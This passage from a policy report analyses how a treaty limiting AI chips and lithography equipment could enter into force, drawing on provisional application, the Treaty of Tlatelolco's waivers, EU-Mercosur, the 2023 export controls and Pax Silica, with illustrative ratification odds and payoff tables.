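To avoid undercounting states that supply machines and materials, drafters could set a separate share for each step in the supply chain. For example, the treaty could require ratification by states that together host 60 per cent of the capacity to make EUV machines, and set the same share for advanced processors and for high-bandwidth memory.

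With so few suppliers, a threshold based on share of supply would have much the same effect as the GDP test in the Pacific agreement. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so any threshold above zero for those machines would require the Netherlands to ratify. Most advanced processors are made in Taiwan, whose government cannot ordinarily ratify, so a treaty requiring 60 per cent of fabrication might never enter into force. A threshold low enough to be met without Taiwan would bring the treaty into force with most of the supply outside it.

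A share rule is more useful for steps with several competing suppliers. American and Japanese firms make many of the same kinds of manufacturing tools, so the rule could let one country's ratification partly replace the other's. The drafters would still need production figures, which companies usually keep secret. The earlier treaties could use GDP and patent counts partly because those figures come from public records.

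### A criterion instead of names

A chip treaty could also require ratification by every state where a company assembles EUV machines or makes advanced processors above some volume. Because chip plants move, this rule has an advantage over an annex of named states. If American plants took over much of Taiwan's production, the list of required states would change without an amendment.

However, a criterion allows substitution only if another country can fill the role. Italy could replace Britain because it had many patents, and the patent court could work well enough with those. If a clause required ratification by the country that makes the most EUV machines, no other country could replace the Netherlands, which is the only supplier. A clause that ranked countries by their exports of all lithography machines might let Japan qualify instead, though its firms make older types. The treaty could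 then meet its threshold without controlling EUV machines.

The choice of year for the figures also matters. The patent agreement used figures from a single past year, so no newcomer could gain a veto during ratification. If a chip treaty used current figures, a country that built up advanced production, as China is trying to do, could become a required state years after the others had signed. Using old figures avoids this, but the treaty may then require ratification by a state whose firms no longer matter.

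### Lowering the threshold after a delay

A chip treaty could also use a two-stage rule like the Pacific agreement's. It could require ratification by all five states for the first two years and by any four after that, perhaps on condition that the four include the United States and the Netherlands. If each state takes 12 months on average, there is a 48 per cent chance that all five have ratified after two years and an 86 per cent chance that at least four have. If the United States and the Netherlands must be among them, the chance of at least four is 71 per cent.

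The deadline would weaken a holdout outside the core. Japan, for instance, could get 25.5 for ratifying last while it had a veto but only 11.5 afterwards, so the others could refuse its demands and wait. But if Japan preferred to free-ride, it could also wait, since the treaty would soon start without it. The drafters could discourage this by limiting outsiders' access to members' chips and equipment, much as the Fiscal Compact limited access to loans.

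Such a penalty would be harder to use against an indispensable state. ASML depends on German mirrors and on light sources from its own subsidiary in California, so Germany and the United States could put great pressure on the Netherlands by withholding these parts. But doing so would also stop production of machines that American, Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers need, as the Dutch government would know.

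## Staggered obligations, provisional application and waivers

A lower threshold brings the whole treaty into force without one of its intended members. Drafters could instead stagger the obligations, so that the most demanding duties begin only when all five states have ratified and the rest start sooner. They could also agree on provisional application, which means applying all or part of the treaty before it enters into force, or let each state waive the entry conditions for itself. Governments can also coordinate their export rules without a treaty.

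| Method | Veto players it avoids | Veto players it only postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered obligations | For the early duties, those in states that have not ratified | For the later duties, the same players |
| Framework treaty with later protocols | None | Legislatures, which vote again on each protocol |
| Provisional application | None | Legislatures, where national law lets the government act first |
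| Waiver | Those in other states | None |
| Coordinated national rules | Most legislatures | Legislatures, if the governments later want a treaty |

### Three stages for a chip treaty

Suppose a treaty enters into force once two states have ratified it, but its duties begin in three stages.

| Stage | Ratifications | Duties | Who bears most of the cost | Chance of starting | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
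| One | Two | Reporting on chip production, preparing inspections | Governments | 99% | 5.4 months |
| Two | Four | Registering each advanced chip and its location | Chip firms and data-centre owners | 74% | 15.4 months |
| Three | Five | Limits on sales or production | Chipmakers, toolmakers and their customers | 33% | 27.4 months |

The chances and waits assume, as before, that each state has an independent 80 per cent chance of ratifying and an average wait of 12 months. These and the other worked figures are illustrations, not forecasts. If the four states had to include the United States, whose firms design most AI chips, stage two would have a 66 per cent chance of starting.

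In the earlier payoff example, each state's controls give each of the five states a benefit of 5 and cost the state imposing them 8. Suppose the controls are introduced in three stages. Stage one brings a benefit of 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, stage two adds a benefit of 1 at a cost of 1.5, and stage three adds the remaining benefit of 3.5 at a cost of 6.

| States that have ratified | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each state outside |
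|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 17 | – |

The third state initially gets 1 whether it joins or not, so it has a reason to ratify only if it wants the later stages. The fifth state gives up 6 to get 17, a gain of 11. It would gain 17 if nothing could begin without it, but would lose 3 by joining after four states had brought the whole treaty into force. The early duties therefore weaken the fifth state's incentive to ratify without reversing it.

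They also lower the most a holdout can demand, from 25.5 to 20.5, because the other four now get 4 each if the talks fail. But if the early duties are useless without the fifth state, each of the four loses 2 while it waits, and the holdout can demand up to 29.5. With 80 per cent chances, the average expected payoff is 7.7 if the early duties work and 4.8 if they don't, compared with 5.6 under a simple all-must-ratify rule.

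Early duties could also reassure legislators who feared foreign inspectors. But a working register might satisfy politicians who wanted some action on AI and make the limits seem less urgent. Buyers would have about a year between stages two and three to stockpile chips. Once four states had ratified, every firm that opposed the limits would know which legislature to lobby.

The first four legislatures still face a hard vote, because each has to approve all three stages at once. A framework convention postpones that vote by setting general duties first and leaving the details to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that this may be the most tractable form for an AI treaty. They warn that it could be as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions unless it also contains specific duties where states already agree. States might already agree on reporting,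 but probably not on sales limits. If the limits were in a protocol, a state could join the convention and attend its meetings without ever ratifying the limits on its firms.

### MIRI's staged path

Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". It starts with the United States and China.

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips.
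2. Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments direct research towards making superintelligence safe.
6. They put the results into practice.

The first three stages of MIRI's path achieve much of what stages one and two do in the chip example, but none of them requires ratification. This avoids most veto players until stage four, when they must decide all at once whether the parties will ban large training runs, move chips into monitored sites and restrict research. By then legislators could at least judge verification methods that had been through trials. However, either government could stop its voluntary reports at any time, whereas a state that had ratified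 the chip treaty would have a legal duty to continue. The smaller chipmaking states also have no defined role before stage four beyond voluntary disclosures and commitments.

### Articles 25 and 18 of the Vienna Convention

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. Provisional application creates binding duties. Unless the states agree otherwise, a government ends it by notifying the other states that it does not intend to become a party. If a parliament votes against the treaty, provisional application continues until the government gives that notice.

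The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) explains that states apply treaties provisionally when a matter is urgent or to build trust. They can apply only part of a treaty, such as the clauses that set up a monitoring body. Five chipmaking governments could therefore begin training inspectors as soon as they signed, much as the Unified Patent Court's members used a provisional phase to appoint judges.

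National law limits what a government can do under provisional application, which the Commission warns is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". A government can usually share its own information, but if it needs a new law to make companies report their production or admit foreign inspectors, it has to wait for the legislature.

Provisional application can also lead to disputes about what a country's laws allow. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, applied provisionally only as far as each signatory's laws permitted. Russia signed it in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia argued that its law did not let it accept such arbitration without parliament's approval. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2021.

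The Article 18 duty not to defeat a signed treaty's object and purpose is much weaker but needs no separate agreement. It binds a signatory until that state makes clear that it will not become a party. It also binds a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. Neither state has to start carrying out the treaty. A Dutch government that had signed a chip treaty could keep licensing ASML's ordinary sales and would not have to admit inspectors, but it might breach Article 18 by rushing through a large sale of EUV machines to a buyer the treaty aimed to exclude. Under an all-must-ratify rule, a wait of many years could end even this duty for states that had already ratified.

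### The EU's agreement with Mercosur

The European Union began applying an interim trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, on 1 May 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court in Case C-460/26 R* (2026) explains that negotiators had also produced a full partnership agreement, to which the EU's member states are parties. The interim agreement contains essentially the same trade obligations, but the EU is the only party on the European side, so the member states don't each have to ratify it.

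The EU-Mercosur agreements still need the European Parliament's consent. In January, Parliament voted 334 to 324 to ask the European Court of Justice whether the agreements were lawful, and it cannot vote on consent until the Court replies, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs refer EU-Mercosur deal to European Court of Justice*. In February, the European Commission's president decided to apply the deal provisionally anyway. Argentina and Uruguay had ratified by then, so the Commission could legally do this, as WAM's *EU decides to provisionally implement Mercosur trade deal* (2026) reports.

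Poland asked the Court to suspend provisional application, but the Court's vice-president refused on 29 September because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely. Poland's main case is still pending, and MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026) says that the opinion Parliament requested could take until early 2028. Parliament might therefore vote almost two years after the duties began, when many firms will have adjusted to them. A chip company might have a stronger case for suspension than Poland did, because it can't recover trade secrets that foreign inspectors have already seen, whereas a government can restore a tariff.

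The last state to ratify can win a concession even when a treaty is already being applied provisionally, as happened with an earlier EU agreement with Ukraine. Much of that agreement was being applied provisionally when Dutch voters rejected it in an advisory referendum in April 2016, and this continued after the vote. The other governments then agreed to a statement limiting what the agreement promised Ukraine, the Netherlands ratified, and the agreement entered into force in September 2017.

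### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Brazil proposed the idea around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, and up to 21 Latin American countries took part in the negotiations. The Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* recounts how the negotiators disagreed about when the treaty should take effect. Brazil wanted to wait until every country in the region, every outside power with territory there and every nuclear power had joined, because one rogue state could endanger them all. Mexico thought that was unrealistic and wanted the treaty to bind each country as it joined. Chile proposed a compromise.

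The text, in OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), published by the agency the treaty created, made Brazil's position the general rule. The treaty would enter into force when:

- every eligible state in the region had ratified it;
- the outside powers with territory there had ratified a protocol keeping that territory free of nuclear weapons;
- every nuclear power had ratified another protocol, which forbade using nuclear weapons against the members;
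- the members had concluded inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

But each signatory could waive any or all of these conditions for itself, when it ratified or later. If a state waived all of them, the treaty bound it at once. Once the treaty bound eleven states this way, they would meet to set up the agency.

Mexico ratified and waived the conditions in September 1967. Barbados became the eleventh state to do both on 25 April 1969, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* gives as the date of entry into force. The table is based on the ratification and waiver dates in OPANAL's *Status del Tratado de Tlatelolco, sus protocolos adicionales y sus enmiendas* (1996), except for the final total, which comes from the Federation.

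| Date | States the treaty bound |
|---|---|
| April 1969 | 11 |
| End of 1979 | 22 |
| End of 1989 | 23 |
| November 1996 | 31 |
| October 2002 | 33 |

The states with the most to give up were among the last to be bound. Brazil ratified in January 1968 but withheld its waiver until May 1994, so the treaty did not bind it for 26 years, during which it ran a secret military nuclear programme. Argentina, which some observers thought could soon build a weapon, ratified and deposited its waiver on 18 January 1994. Chile had ratified in 1974 but deposited its waiver on the same day as Argentina, which suggests it had been waiting for its neighbour.

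The treaty only partly explains Argentina's and Brazil's decisions. Civilian governments had replaced military rule in both countries, and the two had set up a joint nuclear inspection agency in 1991. In 1992 the members amended the treaty at the request of Argentina, Brazil and Chile so that only the International Atomic Energy Agency could carry out special inspections. The late states therefore got the terms changed, though they could not stop the others from starting without them.

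Cuba had made its support conditional on the return of the American base at Guantánamo, among other demands. It ratified in October 2002, although the United States still held the base. Because other states could waive the need for Cuba's ratification, its refusal gave it little leverage. Under Brazil's original rule, the treaty would have taken 35 years to enter into force, assuming the same ratification dates.

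### Would a chipmaker waive while a rival stayed out?

Mexico gave up little by waiving because it had no nuclear weapons, whereas a chipmaking state would give up sales. In the 5-and-8 example, a waiver puts a state back in the position it would be in without a threshold. It does better there by staying out, so it would not waive, but a state whose cost was only 4 would.

Partial waivers might be more attractive. South Korea could waive the requirement that Germany ratify but not the requirement that the United States ratify, because the US firm Micron competes with Korean memory makers. The Netherlands could waive more safely for EUV machines than for older lithography machines, which the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon also sell. Four states could also agree that their waivers take effect only together. Each would then get 12 instead of 0 while the fifth stayed out, but the fifth could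 free-ride, as it could under a four-of-five rule.

Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a state can withdraw its waiver with immediate effect, but leaving the treaty takes three months. A chipmaking state might be more willing to apply an AI treaty before others do if it could stop as soon as a rival began taking its customers. However, other states would have less reason to rely on controls that could end immediately.

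### The 2023 controls on chipmaking tools

Three chipmaking states have already adopted similar restrictions without a treaty. After the United States imposed export controls in October 2022, its toolmakers risked losing Chinese business to Dutch and Japanese competitors. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding but did not publish its text. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July, and Dutch controls on certain advanced machines followed on 1 September.

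The governments used existing powers over export licences, so their legislatures did not have to approve the understanding. The Dutch rules took effect on time even though the cabinet collapsed on 7 July, a week after publishing them. A treaty awaiting a parliamentary vote might well have stalled.

The gap between announcement and enforcement also gave Chinese buyers a reason to buy early. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, although ASML was also filling older orders. Stockpiling between stages two and three of the chip example could be larger, because buyers would know the limits further in advance.

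### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains, on 12 December 2025. Accounts of the first signatories differ. Digital Policy Alert's *Pax Silica Declaration* lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that announced it. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reports that both attended the December meeting but that the Emirates signed in January. Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* counts the Emirates as the ninth signatory and lists Japan and South Korea, but not the Netherlands, among the earlier ones.

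The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the EU signed in June 2026, according to the Polish report *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* (XYZ). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) later listed 21 members, and Taiwan was not among them. All five chokepoint states in the worked examples had therefore signed within about six months of the launch.

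They could sign quickly because they promised very little. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) noted in June that the coalition had so far rested on declarations of principle. On 15 November ten participants signed a further declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It proposes five working groups and supports cooperation in enforcing the participants' "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each government keeps its own export rules. The United States, Japan and South Korea signed it, but the Netherlands and Germany did not.

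Pax Silica also has a different aim from a treaty that restrains AI. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The working groups might help officials agree on how to track chips, but the coalition gives little sign that its members would accept limits on selling them.

### Speed, consent and reversal

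| Instrument | Time to take effect | Legislature's role | How a state can reverse course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration | On signature | Usually none | Stop taking part |
| 2023 tool controls | Six to seven months after the understanding | No vote on the understanding | Change its licensing rules |
| EU–Mercosur interim agreement | Under four months after EU governments authorised it | Consent vote comes later | Give notice |
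| Tlatelolco, by waiver | About two years for the first 11 states | Approval before ratification, where national law requires it | Withdraw the waiver at once |

A government can easily reverse its own licensing rules. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, sales that American rules had barred. He did not need approval from Congress or from the Dutch or Japanese governments. Allies that had tightened their own rules at the United States' request could reasonably wonder how long the American rules would last.

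Acting before the legislature votes can also reduce support for a treaty. Poland told the Court that EU institutions had put selective economic interests ahead of the EU's own treaties. Legislators who think ministers have left them no real choice may demand concessions or reject a text they would otherwise have approved. Secrecy adds to the problem. Dutch members of parliament could question ministers about the 2023 controls but had no published agreement to examine.

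A government does less damage by ending its reporting on chip production than by lifting its sales limits. The other governments keep the information it has already sent, but if it lifts the limits for even a few months, its firms can ship chips and machines that are unlikely to be recovered under any later treaty.
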